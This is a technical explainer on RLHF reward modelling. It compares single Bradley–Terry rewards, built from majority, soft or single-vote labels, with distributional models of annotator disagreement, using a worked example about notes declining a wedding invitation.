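# When modelling annotator disagreement improves on a single Bradley–Terry reward

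## How a reward model turns disagreeing judgements into one score

A reward model gives a language model's response to a prompt a number that represents how much people would like it. Developers train reward models on human judgements, then use them to train chatbots or to pick the best of several drafts. The judgements are usually comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. Annotators often disagree. The standard method fits one scoring function, called a *pooled reward*, to everybody's comparisons without using their identities. Some researchers have proposed richer models, which output a distribution of scores for each response or combine several scoring functions. Whether these models are worth the extra effort depends first on how a split vote affects the single score.

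The wider procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe its usual form in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on human-written responses. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's outputs, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses with high reward. The reward model is typically also a language model, with the layer that predicts the next word replaced by one that outputs a single number.

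Suppose a user asks for help declining a colleague's wedding invitation. Response A is a two-sentence note, ready to send. Response B is a question about how close the two colleagues are, followed by three drafts. Of five annotators, three prefer A and two prefer B, so the *vote share*, the fraction who prefer the first response, is 60%.

### The Bradley–Terry score

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives it as the basis of the most common reward-model objective. The Bradley–Terry (BT) model makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the difference between two rewards:

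$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the reward. Solving the formula for the reward margin gives the log odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the vote share. A 60% share gives a margin of $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41, an even split gives zero, and a unanimous vote gives an infinite margin. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these margins unchanged, so only differences between those rewards are meaningful.

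Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices. With $y_w$ for the response an annotator preferred and $y_l$ for the other, each comparison contributes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out what this assumes about the five people. Every response has one true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility and picks the response with the higher total. Across randomly drawn annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, with the same spread for every pair. On this account, two people chose B because their biases happened to favour B by more than the 0.41 gap.

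Because the spread is fixed, a BT model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. The margin would be near zero for two nearly identical notes that nobody has a strong preference between, and also for two very different notes that split people evenly, with strong preferences on both sides.

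### Majority labels, soft labels and single votes

A developer can record the five votes in several ways, and the choice matters more than it might seem to.

The first option is a *hard label*, which records A as preferred because it won the majority and drops the two dissenting votes. The loss for this pair is then $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin of A over B. The loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, so the pair alone has no finite best margin. In a real network the same parameters score many pairs, which restrains the margin somewhat. If the population splits 60–40 on a large family of similar pairs, and five fresh annotators judge each pair, the majority will favour the A-like response about 68% of the time. A model fitted to these majority labels learns a margin of about 0.77, nearly double the 0.41 that matches the 60–40 split. With 101 annotators per pair, the majority would favour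 the A-like response about 98% of the time, and the margin would be close to 3.9.

Under majority labels, hiring more annotators makes the model more overconfident. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, prove a version of this for logistic regression. The predicted probabilities of a classifier trained on majority votes roughly match the chance that a majority of $m$ labellers is right. Its coefficients point in the right direction but are too large by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{m}$. Majority labels do have an advantage when the assumed model of labelling is wrong, because they keep their modest gains from extra labellers while methods that use every label lose their larger ones.

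The second option is a *soft label*, which uses the vote share itself as the target. The loss becomes

$$-0.6\,\log\sigma(m) - 0.4\,\log\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(m) - 0.6$, so the minimum lies where the predicted probability is 60% and the margin is 0.41.

The third option is to ask only one person. A randomly chosen annotator prefers A with probability 0.6, which gives a loss of $-\log\sigma(m)$, and prefers B with probability 0.4, which gives $-\log(1-\sigma(m))$. The expected loss equals the soft-label loss above, so with unlimited data, single votes and soft labels lead to the same reward. Single votes are noisier because one vote has five times the variance of a five-person average.

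Both practices are common. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each because of cost. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) observe that datasets with several votes per pair typically reduce them to a majority label. They find this surprising, since the soft-label loss is the true log-likelihood under BT. The familiar complaint that BT training discards disagreement is therefore true of majority labels. Single votes preserve disagreement across the dataset, provided the network generalises over similar pairs and does not memorise each vote as though it had been unanimous.

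### From the score to the trained model

The language model under training is called the *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability for each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The usual objective is expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from the first stage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

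KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on that divergence. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) uses the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If the reference model produces A and B equally often, the odds of A over B become $e^{0.41/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ the odds are 1.5, which reproduces the 60–40 split. At $\beta = 0.1$ they are about 58, which gives a 98–2 split. Even a perfectly accurate reward can therefore produce a policy that rarely produces the response the minority prefers, because the developer's choice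 of $\beta$ determines how much a small margin is amplified.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves that formula for the reward. The reward equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels in any comparison of two responses to it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this log-ratio into the BT loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The reward is then implicit in the policy, so DPO does not require a separate reward model.

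### Hidden context and two kinds of uncertainty

The reward model receives a prompt and a response, but no information about the annotators, such as that the two who preferred B had perhaps once offended a colleague with a curt note. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for information that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes the annotator's identity, momentary carelessness, and the instruction the annotator was following. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, for example, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, and the input to a reward model trained on the combined data does not show which rule produced which label.

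Formally, the utility $u(y, z)$ depends on the response $y$ and a hidden variable $z$. The vote share for A is the probability, over random draws of $z$, that $u(A,z)$ exceeds $u(B,z)$, with ties counting half. With unlimited data, the BT loss depends on $z$ only through these vote shares. Any two populations with the same vote shares on the same pairs therefore yield the same pooled reward, however different the people in them are. For example, three firm supporters of A and two firm supporters of B give the same expected vote share as five waverers who would each choose A three times in five.

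Disagreement of this kind is one source of uncertainty about the next vote, and scarce data is another. They are easy to confuse because both pull predictions towards 50%. If 60% of people preferred B to A, a majority of a five-person panel would still choose A nearly a third of the time. The standard error of a 60% share is 22 percentage points with five annotators and about 2 points with five hundred. Collecting more votes shrinks this error but doesn't change the 60–40 split. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed their distributional model to represent that split, so its distribution of scores for a response need not narrow to a point, even with infinite data. Machine-learning papers often call uncertainty from disagreement aleatoric and uncertainty from scarce data epistemic.

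### Scoring a prediction about a split vote

Which reward model predicts votes best can depend on the measure used. *Accuracy* is the fraction of pairs on which the model gives the higher reward to the chosen response, usually the one the majority preferred. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability $\hat p$ and the vote share $p$. *Cross-entropy* is the average of $-p\log\hat p - (1-p)\log(1-\hat p)$, the same quantity as the soft-label loss. Lower is better for the Brier score and cross-entropy, and both are lowest when $\hat p = p$. Four possible predictions for the wedding pair score as follows.

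| Predicted share for A | Agrees with majority | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | yes | 0 | 0.673 |
| 68% | yes | 0.0064 | 0.687 |
| 95% | yes | 0.1225 | 1.229 |
| 40% | no | 0.0400 | 0.754 |

Accuracy cannot separate the first three rows. The other two measures rank the 95% prediction last, below a prediction that backs the wrong response.

*Calibration* means that predicted probabilities match observed vote shares. Halpern and colleagues require this for each pair of responses, which is stricter than the everyday sense, where events forecast at 60% should happen 60% of the time. If the order of the responses were random, a useless model that predicted 50% for every pair would pass the everyday test.

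No model can reach a perfect score on any of these measures when tested on real votes. Against individual votes, no model can exceed 60% accuracy on this pair. InstructGPT's reward models predicted their own labellers' choices 72% of the time, about as often as those labellers agreed with one another. Halpern and colleagues show that estimating the vote share from $n$ annotators adds, on average, a constant to every model's Brier score. For a 60–40 pair with five annotators, the constant is 0.048, several times the gap between the first two rows of the table. It favours neither model, but the noise means that detecting a small difference takes many pairs. Cross-entropy can fall only from 0.693, the score for predicting an even split, to 0.673, so even a perfect model of disagreement can show little improvement on closely split pairs.

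### Probabilities, rankings and policies

A single reward might match a richer model in one respect and fail in another. For example, doubling the pooled reward doesn't change the ranking of responses, so the highest-scoring draft out of many stays the same. Sun and colleagues stress that, for choosing that draft, a reward needs to be right only up to an order-preserving transformation. But doubling the reward raises the predicted share for A from 60% to 69% and changes the KL-penalised policy just as halving $\beta$ would. Matching the probabilities doesn't settle what the policy should be either. A developer with a distribution of scores or several reward functions must still choose what to maximise, and one possible target, the average reward across annotators, is not something a vote share measures directly.

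Whether modelling disagreement improves on a single Bradley–Terry reward depends on whether one reward can give the same preference probabilities as the richer model, whether it can rank responses the same way, and whether it can lead to the same best policy.

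## The case for one reward: when disagreement collapses into a single score

Disagreement alone is no argument against a single reward. BT already allows for annotators with firm but different tastes, provided that the differences between their personal biases follow a logistic distribution. Sun and colleagues point out that this holds for every pair of responses if the biases are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. Vote shares in such a population fit the BT formula exactly, so one number per response predicts a random annotator's vote as well as any distribution of scores or collection of reward functions could, even if people split 60–40 on one pair and 90–10 on another.

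Other patterns of disagreement don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Even then, a pooled reward may rank the responses correctly while getting the probabilities wrong, and a developer who wants one policy for everybody may need only one reward.

### Matching the probabilities

Under BT, odds multiply along a chain of responses. If annotators favour A over B by 1.5 to 1, and B over C by 2 to 1, they must favour A over C by 3 to 1, which is a 75% share. Log odds are reward margins, and the margin from A to C is the sum of the two smaller ones. With $p_{AB}$ for the share who prefer A to B, the condition is

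$$\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}} \times \frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}} = \frac{p_{AC}}{p_{CA}}$$

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this "transitivity of odds" to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good and show that it implies the BT formula.

A single Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce the vote shares if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. When they do, every chain of comparisons leading from one response to another gives the same total log odds. We can therefore build the reward by setting one response's reward to zero and giving every other response the total along any chain from the first response to it. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves this for any connected set of comparisons without unanimous votes. If the data cover every pair, it is enough to check loops of three responses, a condition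 that *The Bradley--Terry condition is $L_1$--testable* (2016) calls balanced triangles.

Pooling annotators with different preferences can make the test fail. Suppose there are three notes for declining the wedding invitation: one warm, one neutral and one curt. Half the annotators care about tone, and their rewards for the three notes are 3, 0 and −3. The other half are indifferent and choose at random. Each half on its own follows BT. Given warm and neutral, 95.3% of the first half and 50% of the second choose warm, for a pooled share of 72.6%. Neutral against curt splits the same way. The odds are 2.65 to 1 each time, so BT predicts odds of 7.04 to 1 for warm against curt, or a share of 87.6%, but the true share is 74.9%.

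The people who care about tone are already nearly unanimous on the adjacent pairs, so doubling their reward gap from 3 to 6 only raises their agreement from 95.3% to 99.8%. The indifferent half stays at 50%, so no gap could push the pooled share above 75%. If the training data contain all three pairs equally often, the pooled reward has a compromise margin of 0.71 between neighbours.

| Comparison | True share | Prediction from the adjacent pairs | Best BT fit to all three pairs |
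|---|---|---|---|
| Warm over neutral | 72.6% | 72.6% | 67.0% |
| Neutral over curt | 72.6% | 72.6% | 67.0% |
| Warm over curt | 74.9% | 87.6% | 80.5% |

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a mixture of BT populations need not be a BT population, so the formula can describe each person well and still fail to describe the group. They add that the classic justifications for the formula, such as the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom, concern the choices of one individual.

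One measurement on real votes found only a tiny violation of BT. Xing took votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Even the best-fitting set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained. In simulated votes that obeyed BT, chance alone produced an average of 2.5%, and a value as high as 4.2% appeared less than 1% of the time. The violation is therefore real, but after a correction for sampling noise, the best single score loses only about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison. Near an even split, a prediction that is wrong by roughly two percentage points loses the same amount. The best fit in the tone example loses about nine times as much.

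The Arena result is weaker evidence about reward models than about leaderboards, because the competitors are whole language models and each vote share averages over many prompts as well as many people. That averaging could cancel loops that exist on individual prompts, and Xing warns that it could also create them. Even a good fit doesn't show what the score measures. If annotators all give a bonus to familiar formats, the bonus becomes part of each response's score, and the odds still multiply.

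### Two responses per prompt

Many preference datasets cannot fail the odds test, because each prompt comes with only two responses. Sun and colleagues describe this as the typical case, with each response appearing in a single comparison. Each prompt then has one vote share and no loop of comparisons to check it against. If a distributional model predicts a 63% share for a pair, a BT reward with a margin of $\ln(63/37)$, about 0.53, predicts the same. Any share strictly between 0 and 100% has a matching margin. The distributional model's extra expressiveness therefore adds nothing on such data, even if the annotators belong to sharply opposed groups.

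More responses per prompt do not necessarily change this. If nine comparisons link ten responses without forming a loop, a single reward can still match every vote share. The data can contradict BT only once at least one more comparison closes a loop.

However, a reward model has to score responses that were not in its training data. It scores each response independently of the one it is compared with, and a developer may later use it to choose among dozens of drafts for one prompt. Comparisons among those drafts form many loops, even though nobody collected votes on them. A richer model might also learn the right pattern from fewer examples, because its structure suits the way people disagree. If a distributional model beats BT on a test set with two responses per prompt, its advantage must be of this kind, since some single reward fits every vote share in that test set perfectly.

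### Keeping the ranking

The compromise reward in the tone example gets all three probabilities wrong, but it still ranks the warm note first and the curt note last, which is enough for picking the best of several drafts.

If the data contain every pair of responses to a prompt equally often, the pooled BT reward ranks responses by their overall win rate, also known as the Borda count. When the model predicts too few wins for a response, raising that response's score lowers the loss, so at the minimum each response's total predicted wins equal its actual wins. Since higher scores mean more predicted wins, the scores rank responses in the same order as their actual wins. So one response will outrank another if it does at least as well against every third response and wins the direct comparison between the two. Several plausible kinds of disagreement guarantee this for the response with the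 higher average reward, in which case the pooled reward preserves the order of the average rewards.

**Independent deviations.** An annotator's reward for response $a$ is $\bar u(a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $\bar u(a)$ is the average over annotators and $\varepsilon(a)$ is this annotator's deviation from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward ranks responses by $\bar u$ if the deviations are independent and identically distributed across responses and every gap in average reward shifts some votes.

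Suppose response A has a higher average reward than response B. Their deviations from those averages follow the same distribution and are independent of the deviation of any third response C, so A beats C at least as often as B does. When A and B are compared directly, the difference between their deviations is equally likely to favour either one, so A's higher average gives it the majority. A therefore has the higher win rate. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so the order holds even where the logistic curve is wrong.

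Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy, because it requires that how far an annotator departs from the average on one response be unrelated to how far they depart on another. But someone who likes warm notes more than most people do will probably like the next warm note more than most people do, too.

**Gaussian tastes.** Bell-shaped tastes allow some of this correlation. A Gaussian reward model gives each response a mean $\bar u$ and a standard deviation $s$. In the version that Fang and colleagues analyse, the predicted share for A over B is

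$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar u(A)-\bar u(B)}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $s$ is the same for every response, the denominator is a constant. The two-output model then has a single scaled margin per pair, just as BT does, and the order of the means decides every majority.

The variance of the *difference* between two responses has to stay constant, so tastes may be correlated as long as the correlation is equal for all pairs. For example, an annotator who is generous to everything adds the same amount to both scores, so the difference doesn't change.

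The formula uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, but Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fits are usually very similar. If adjacent pairs split 72.6% to 27.4%, the Gaussian model predicts 88.6% for the outer pair and BT predicts 87.6%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives the exact version of the reduction, in which a model with random scores becomes BT when the score difference follows a logistic distribution with unit scale.

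Annotators may agree about what is good and differ only in how reliably they notice it, which Liu and colleagues describe as a common way to model differences between annotators. Annotator $k$ prefers A to B with probability $\sigma\big(\beta_k\,(r(A)-r(B))\big)$, where $r$ is the shared reward and $\beta_k$ measures reliability. (This $\beta_k$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ of the KL penalty.) If no $\beta_k$ is negative and some are positive, each annotator's probability either rises with the reward gap or stays at 50%, so the pooled share of annotators who prefer A rises with the gap. A response with a higher reward therefore wins more often against any given rival.

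The tone example fits this case because its two halves vote as if they shared the rewards 1, 0 and −1, with a reliability of 3 in one half and 0 in the other. This explains why the ranking was preserved even though the tastes are neither independent nor constant in variance.

Reliability can also differ between prompts, as Liu and colleagues suspect it does, without changing the order of responses within a prompt, but differences between pairs of responses to the same prompt can change that order. Xing gives an example with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, in which annotators pay close attention only when they compare the middle response with the worst. At one strength of this effect, the best response wins 60% of the votes against each of the others, and the middle response wins 88% against the worst. The majority is right about every pair, but the middle response has a higher overall win rate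 than the best, 64% against 60%, so the pooled reward ranks it first.

Annotators who systematically reverse the shared reward are another threat. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) discusses models that give such annotators a negative reliability. Suppose 60% of annotators follow the shared reward weakly (reliability 0.5) and 40% reverse it strongly (reliability −3). A response whose shared reward is higher by 1 gets only 39% of the votes, while one whose reward is higher by 6 gets 57%. If the minority were only as strong as the majority, it would shrink the margins, but the better response would still get most of the votes.

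Where the reward is shared, knowing who cast each vote can still help. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes methods that estimate each annotator's precision together with a common set of scores, giving less weight to people who choose almost at random. These methods model disagreement but still produce one score per response. In the tone example, such a method would ignore the indifferent half and recover the full rewards of 3, 0 and −3. Whether it should depends on whether those people were careless or truly didn't mind, and their votes look the same either way.

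### One policy for everyone

A developer often has to train one policy for a whole population. The chatbot may not know which kind of user it is talking to, and Shirali and colleagues note that a common policy can also be preferable where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Suppose the developer wants to maximise the average user's reward. With $r(y;u)$ for the reward of user $u$, the objective is

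$$\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(y;u)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\bar r(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\bar r(y)=\mathbb{E}_u[r(y;u)]$ is the average reward. The two sides are equal because expected reward is linear: averaging over users and then over responses gives the same result in either order. The penalty doesn't depend on the user, so it stays as it is. The best policy therefore has the same form as before, with $\bar r$ as the reward.

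This objective depends only on the average reward across the population. A response that gives everyone a reward of 1 counts the same as one that gives half the users 5 and the other half −3. A distributional reward model would provide a mean and a spread for each response, but the objective would use only the mean. If the developer had a separate reward function for each group, their weighted average would be a single reward function, and training on it would lead to the same policy.

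Shirali and colleagues argue against a broad class of goals that a developer might prefer to maximising an average, such as protecting the group that fares worst. They consider any rule $f$ that combines all user types' rewards for a response into one number. Their Proposition 3.1 states that the preference data can determine the result only if $f$ is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant.

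Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, no amount of data could detect a constant, say 4, added to all of one type's rewards. A well-defined rule must therefore give the same answer whatever constant each type's rewards happen to carry. Take the rule that maximises the reward of the worse-off type:

| | Reward for type 1 | Reward for type 2 | Lower of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
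| Response A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Response B | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A, after adding 4 for type 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B, after adding 4 for type 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

The worst-off rule chooses A before the shift and B after it, although no annotator would vote differently. The average favours B by 0.5 both times. To complete the proof, Shirali and colleagues reason that the gap $f$ assigns between two responses can depend only on how much each type's reward differs between them. This gives the equation $\psi(r+\Delta)=\psi(r)+\psi(\Delta)$, whose only continuous solutions are linear.

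The result depends heavily on some of its assumptions. There must be enough possible responses for each type's rewards to take any value in some interval, and $f$ must be continuous or monotonic. The proposition as worded also requires only a stable *ordering* of responses, which is slightly too weak, because the exponential of the average reward gives a stable ordering too but isn't affine. The conclusion does follow from the requirement that motivates the proposition, that the best KL-penalised policy should stay the same, because that policy depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as their order.

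A more important restriction is that $f$ may use only the rewards for the response in question. A developer could instead set every type's reward for some baseline response to zero, then maximise the lowest reward across types. Adding a constant to one type's rewards would then make no difference. The proposition doesn't cover this rule, because the rule also uses rewards for the baseline, and Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that the Borda count is exempt for a similar reason. The proposition therefore shows that the votes alone don't fix a common zero point, so the developer would have to choose one, but it doesn't show that concern for the worst-off is incoherent.

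Averaging people's rewards involves an implicit choice of a common unit, though it needs no common zero point. Under BT, the unit is the noise in each person's choices. If two people care equally about tone, the one who chooses more consistently appears to have larger rewards and so gets more weight. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), which also aims at average utility, deals with this by assuming that all labellers share the same noise level. The proposition does not require equal weights, but Shirali and colleagues treat equal weighting as the natural default and say that any departure from it needs a strong justification.

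### The average reward and the pooled reward

The argument from linearity supports training on a single reward, the average. It supports the pooled reward only if both rewards lead to the same policy. In the tone example, the average rewards are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, while the pooled rewards from BT training on all three pairs are 0.71, 0 and −0.71. If the reference model produces the three notes equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the policy trained on the average reward writes the warm note 79% of the time and the curt one 4% of the time. With the pooled reward, the figures are 58% and 14%.

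A developer could correct this by lowering $\beta$ to 0.47, since the pooled rewards here are the average rewards on a smaller scale. Developers tune $\beta$ anyway, so an error of scale may do no harm. But they usually have to use one value of $\beta$ for all prompts. On a prompt where everybody cares about tone in the same way, the pooled reward already equals the average, so the lower $\beta$ would exaggerate every margin.

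The two rewards nearly coincide when each person's preferences are weak compared with the noise in their choices. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so averaging people's probabilities is almost the same as averaging their rewards. If the tone-minded half had rewards of 0.3, 0 and −0.3, BT would predict 57.4% for the outer pair, and the true share would be 57.3%. The two rewards also coincide when everyone has the same reward gaps, however strong the preferences are. When preferences are strong and differ between people, the pooled reward follows overall win rates rather than the average reward, however many votes the developer collects. The developer cannot always compute the average reward instead. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that the average cannot be recovered if each user contributes only one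 comparison.

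## The case for a distribution of scores for each response

Suppose all annotators give a plain wedding note 3 out of 5, while half give a joking note 5 and half give it 1. Votes between the two notes split evenly, so a Bradley–Terry model gives them the same reward. Supporters of distributional reward models argue that the plain note is mediocre and the joking note is divisive, and that a developer may want to treat them differently. They want the model to output a distribution of scores for each response. Its width would show how much people's judgements of the response vary.

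Contested pairs are common. In two datasets that keep each annotator's judgement, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators backed different responses on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which every preference was slight. BT models trained on these datasets gave contested pairs margins much like those of pairs on which annotators agreed, even when each vote was a separate training example. Separate votes preserve disagreement in principle, so the fault seems to lie in how the networks generalised rather than in the BT formula. Still, given one contested pair and one agreed pair, the paper's distributional models were 16 percentage points more likely than standard reward models to pick out the contested one.

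### A mean and a variance

The simplest distributional model gives each response a bell curve of scores, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. Fang and colleagues train a language model with two output layers instead of one, the first for the mean score $\mu$ and the second for the variance $s^2$, which a smooth function keeps positive. To predict a vote, the model draws a score for each response from that response's curve and predicts a vote for the one with the higher draw. This gives the Gaussian formula from the previous section, $\Phi(z)$, where $z$ is the gap between the means divided by $\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}$.

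The loss has the same form as before, with the normal curve $\Phi$ in place of the logistic one. For a vote share $p$ it is

$$-p\log\Phi(z)-(1-p)\log\big(1-\Phi(z)\big)$$

and a single vote for A contributes $-\log\Phi(z)$.

How often a response beats others can depend on how much people disagree about it, as well as on its average score. Suppose scores for the plain note and the joking note both have a mean of 3, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and 2. A warm note with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 beats the plain note 92% of the time but the joking note only 69% of the time, because some people will still prefer the joke. A single BT reward for each response can't match these votes. The plain and joking notes split votes evenly against each other, so they need equal rewards, but then the warm note would have to beat both equally often. A model with a distribution for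 each response can therefore learn something about spread from votes alone, though doubling every mean and standard deviation would leave all its predictions unchanged.

### Fixed score levels

A bell curve is a poor description of the joking note. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, it peaks at 3, a score nobody gave. The categorical model that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their mean-and-variance model can have several peaks. It fixes a set of evenly spaced scores $u_1 < \dots < u_n$, and the network outputs a probability for each one. The predicted share for A is

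$$P(A \succ B)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_A(u_i)\,p_B(u_j)\,w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i>u_j$, one half if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The loss for a vote in favour of A is the negative logarithm of this sum.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a version that needs no new output layer. The prompt contains an instruction to give a score from 1 to 9 and ends with "Score:". The language model already assigns a probability to each digit as the next token, and rescaling these nine probabilities to sum to one gives the distribution. The loss is similar to the categorical one, except that a tie counts as zero instead of one half.

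This small change affects the shape of the distributions. Moving a little probability from score $k$ to $k+1$ for the preferred response raises the predicted share in proportion to the other response's probability of scoring exactly $k$, and never lowers it. Each vote therefore pushes the preferred response towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1. If votes on a pair split 60–40, the loss is lowest when A outscores B 60% of the time and the two never tie. This happens if B always scores 5 and A scores 9 with probability 60% and 1 otherwise, or if A always scores 5 and B is split between 1 and 9 in the same way. Two overlapping humps do worse because the two scores sometimes tie. The model can thus produce two peaks for a response even if every annotator is a waverer and there are no opposing camps.

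The paper argues that several peaks in the score distribution let its model capture disagreement among annotators, but an appendix defines disagreement narrowly. In its example, two annotators prefer the same response, but one rates the pair as good and normal while the other rates it as good and bad, so they differ only about the size of the gap. The paper also adds a second training method that uses labels of good, normal or bad to shift probability towards scores of 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3. For general prompts, these labels come mostly from GPT-4o, so they tie the scores to a scale of quality but don't show how much people disagree.

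### Scores drawn from noise

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, drop both the bell curve and the fixed levels. They borrow a method from image generation, in which a network learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. During training, they take a known rating $r_0$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$r_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,r_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

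The number $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step $t$ increases, so later steps contain more noise. A small network takes $r_t$, $t$ and a frozen language model's representation of the prompt and response as input, and learns to predict $\epsilon$ by minimising squared error. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. Repeating this from 32 random starting points gives 32 scores. If people's ratings of similar responses cluster at both ends of the scale, the 32 scores should too.

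Wang and colleagues checked this on HelpSteer2, where several people rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale. The model's scores formed separate clusters for 38% of responses whose human ratings lay within one point of each other, 56% of those with ratings at least two points apart, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings. Clusters were more common when raters disagreed, but they are a weak signal of disagreement. About 43% of responses in the dataset had ratings at least two points apart, and at these rates, separate clusters raise the chance of such a gap only to about 53%.

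The method needs ratings, but most preference data contain only comparisons. For such data, Wang and colleagues invent ratings by giving the preferred response a target of 0.5 and the rejected one a target of −0.5, and they add a BT loss on the denoised scores to reinforce the order. These targets record wins and losses but not how much anyone liked the response. A mediocre note that beats bad rivals and loses to good ones would receive both targets, and so would a note that splits annotators. The version trained on comparisons therefore has trouble telling these two notes apart, which is the reason for using a distribution of scores in the first place.

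### Measuring hidden context across a dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues also use the distributions to estimate how much hidden context a whole dataset contains. They adapt $r^2$, the measure of explained variation in regression:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_y[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}_y[\mu(y)]+\mathbb{E}_y[s^2(y)]}$$

The numerator of $r^2$ is the variance of the mean scores across responses. The denominator is that variance plus the average variance within a response. An $r^2$ of 1 means that the response determines its score completely, and $1-r^2$ is the fraction of variation that the model attributes to hidden context.

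Their synthetic test shows how the measure works. Each response is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility is $a$. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin flip makes the utility either $2a$ or zero, so the average is still $a$. The distributional models correctly produced wide distributions above 0.8. The average utilities have a variance of 0.083 and the average variance within a response is 0.163, so the true utilities give an $r^2$ of 0.34. Hidden context accounts for the other two thirds of the variance, although it affects only a fifth of the responses.

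They then trained both of their models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

| Training comparisons | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both columns, $r^2$ falls when the two kinds of judgement are mixed, as expected. But a value of 0.53 corresponds to mixed instructions in one column and a single instruction in the other. A developer can use $r^2$ to compare datasets under the same model, but a single value isn't enough to determine how much hidden context there is, partly because momentary carelessness also lowers $r^2$.

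### Using the spread to be cautious

A developer who wants to avoid responses that some people strongly dislike can replace the mean with a low quantile. The $q$-quantile is the score below which a fraction $q$ of the distribution lies. For a bell curve it is

$$\mu+\Phi^{-1}(q)\,s$$

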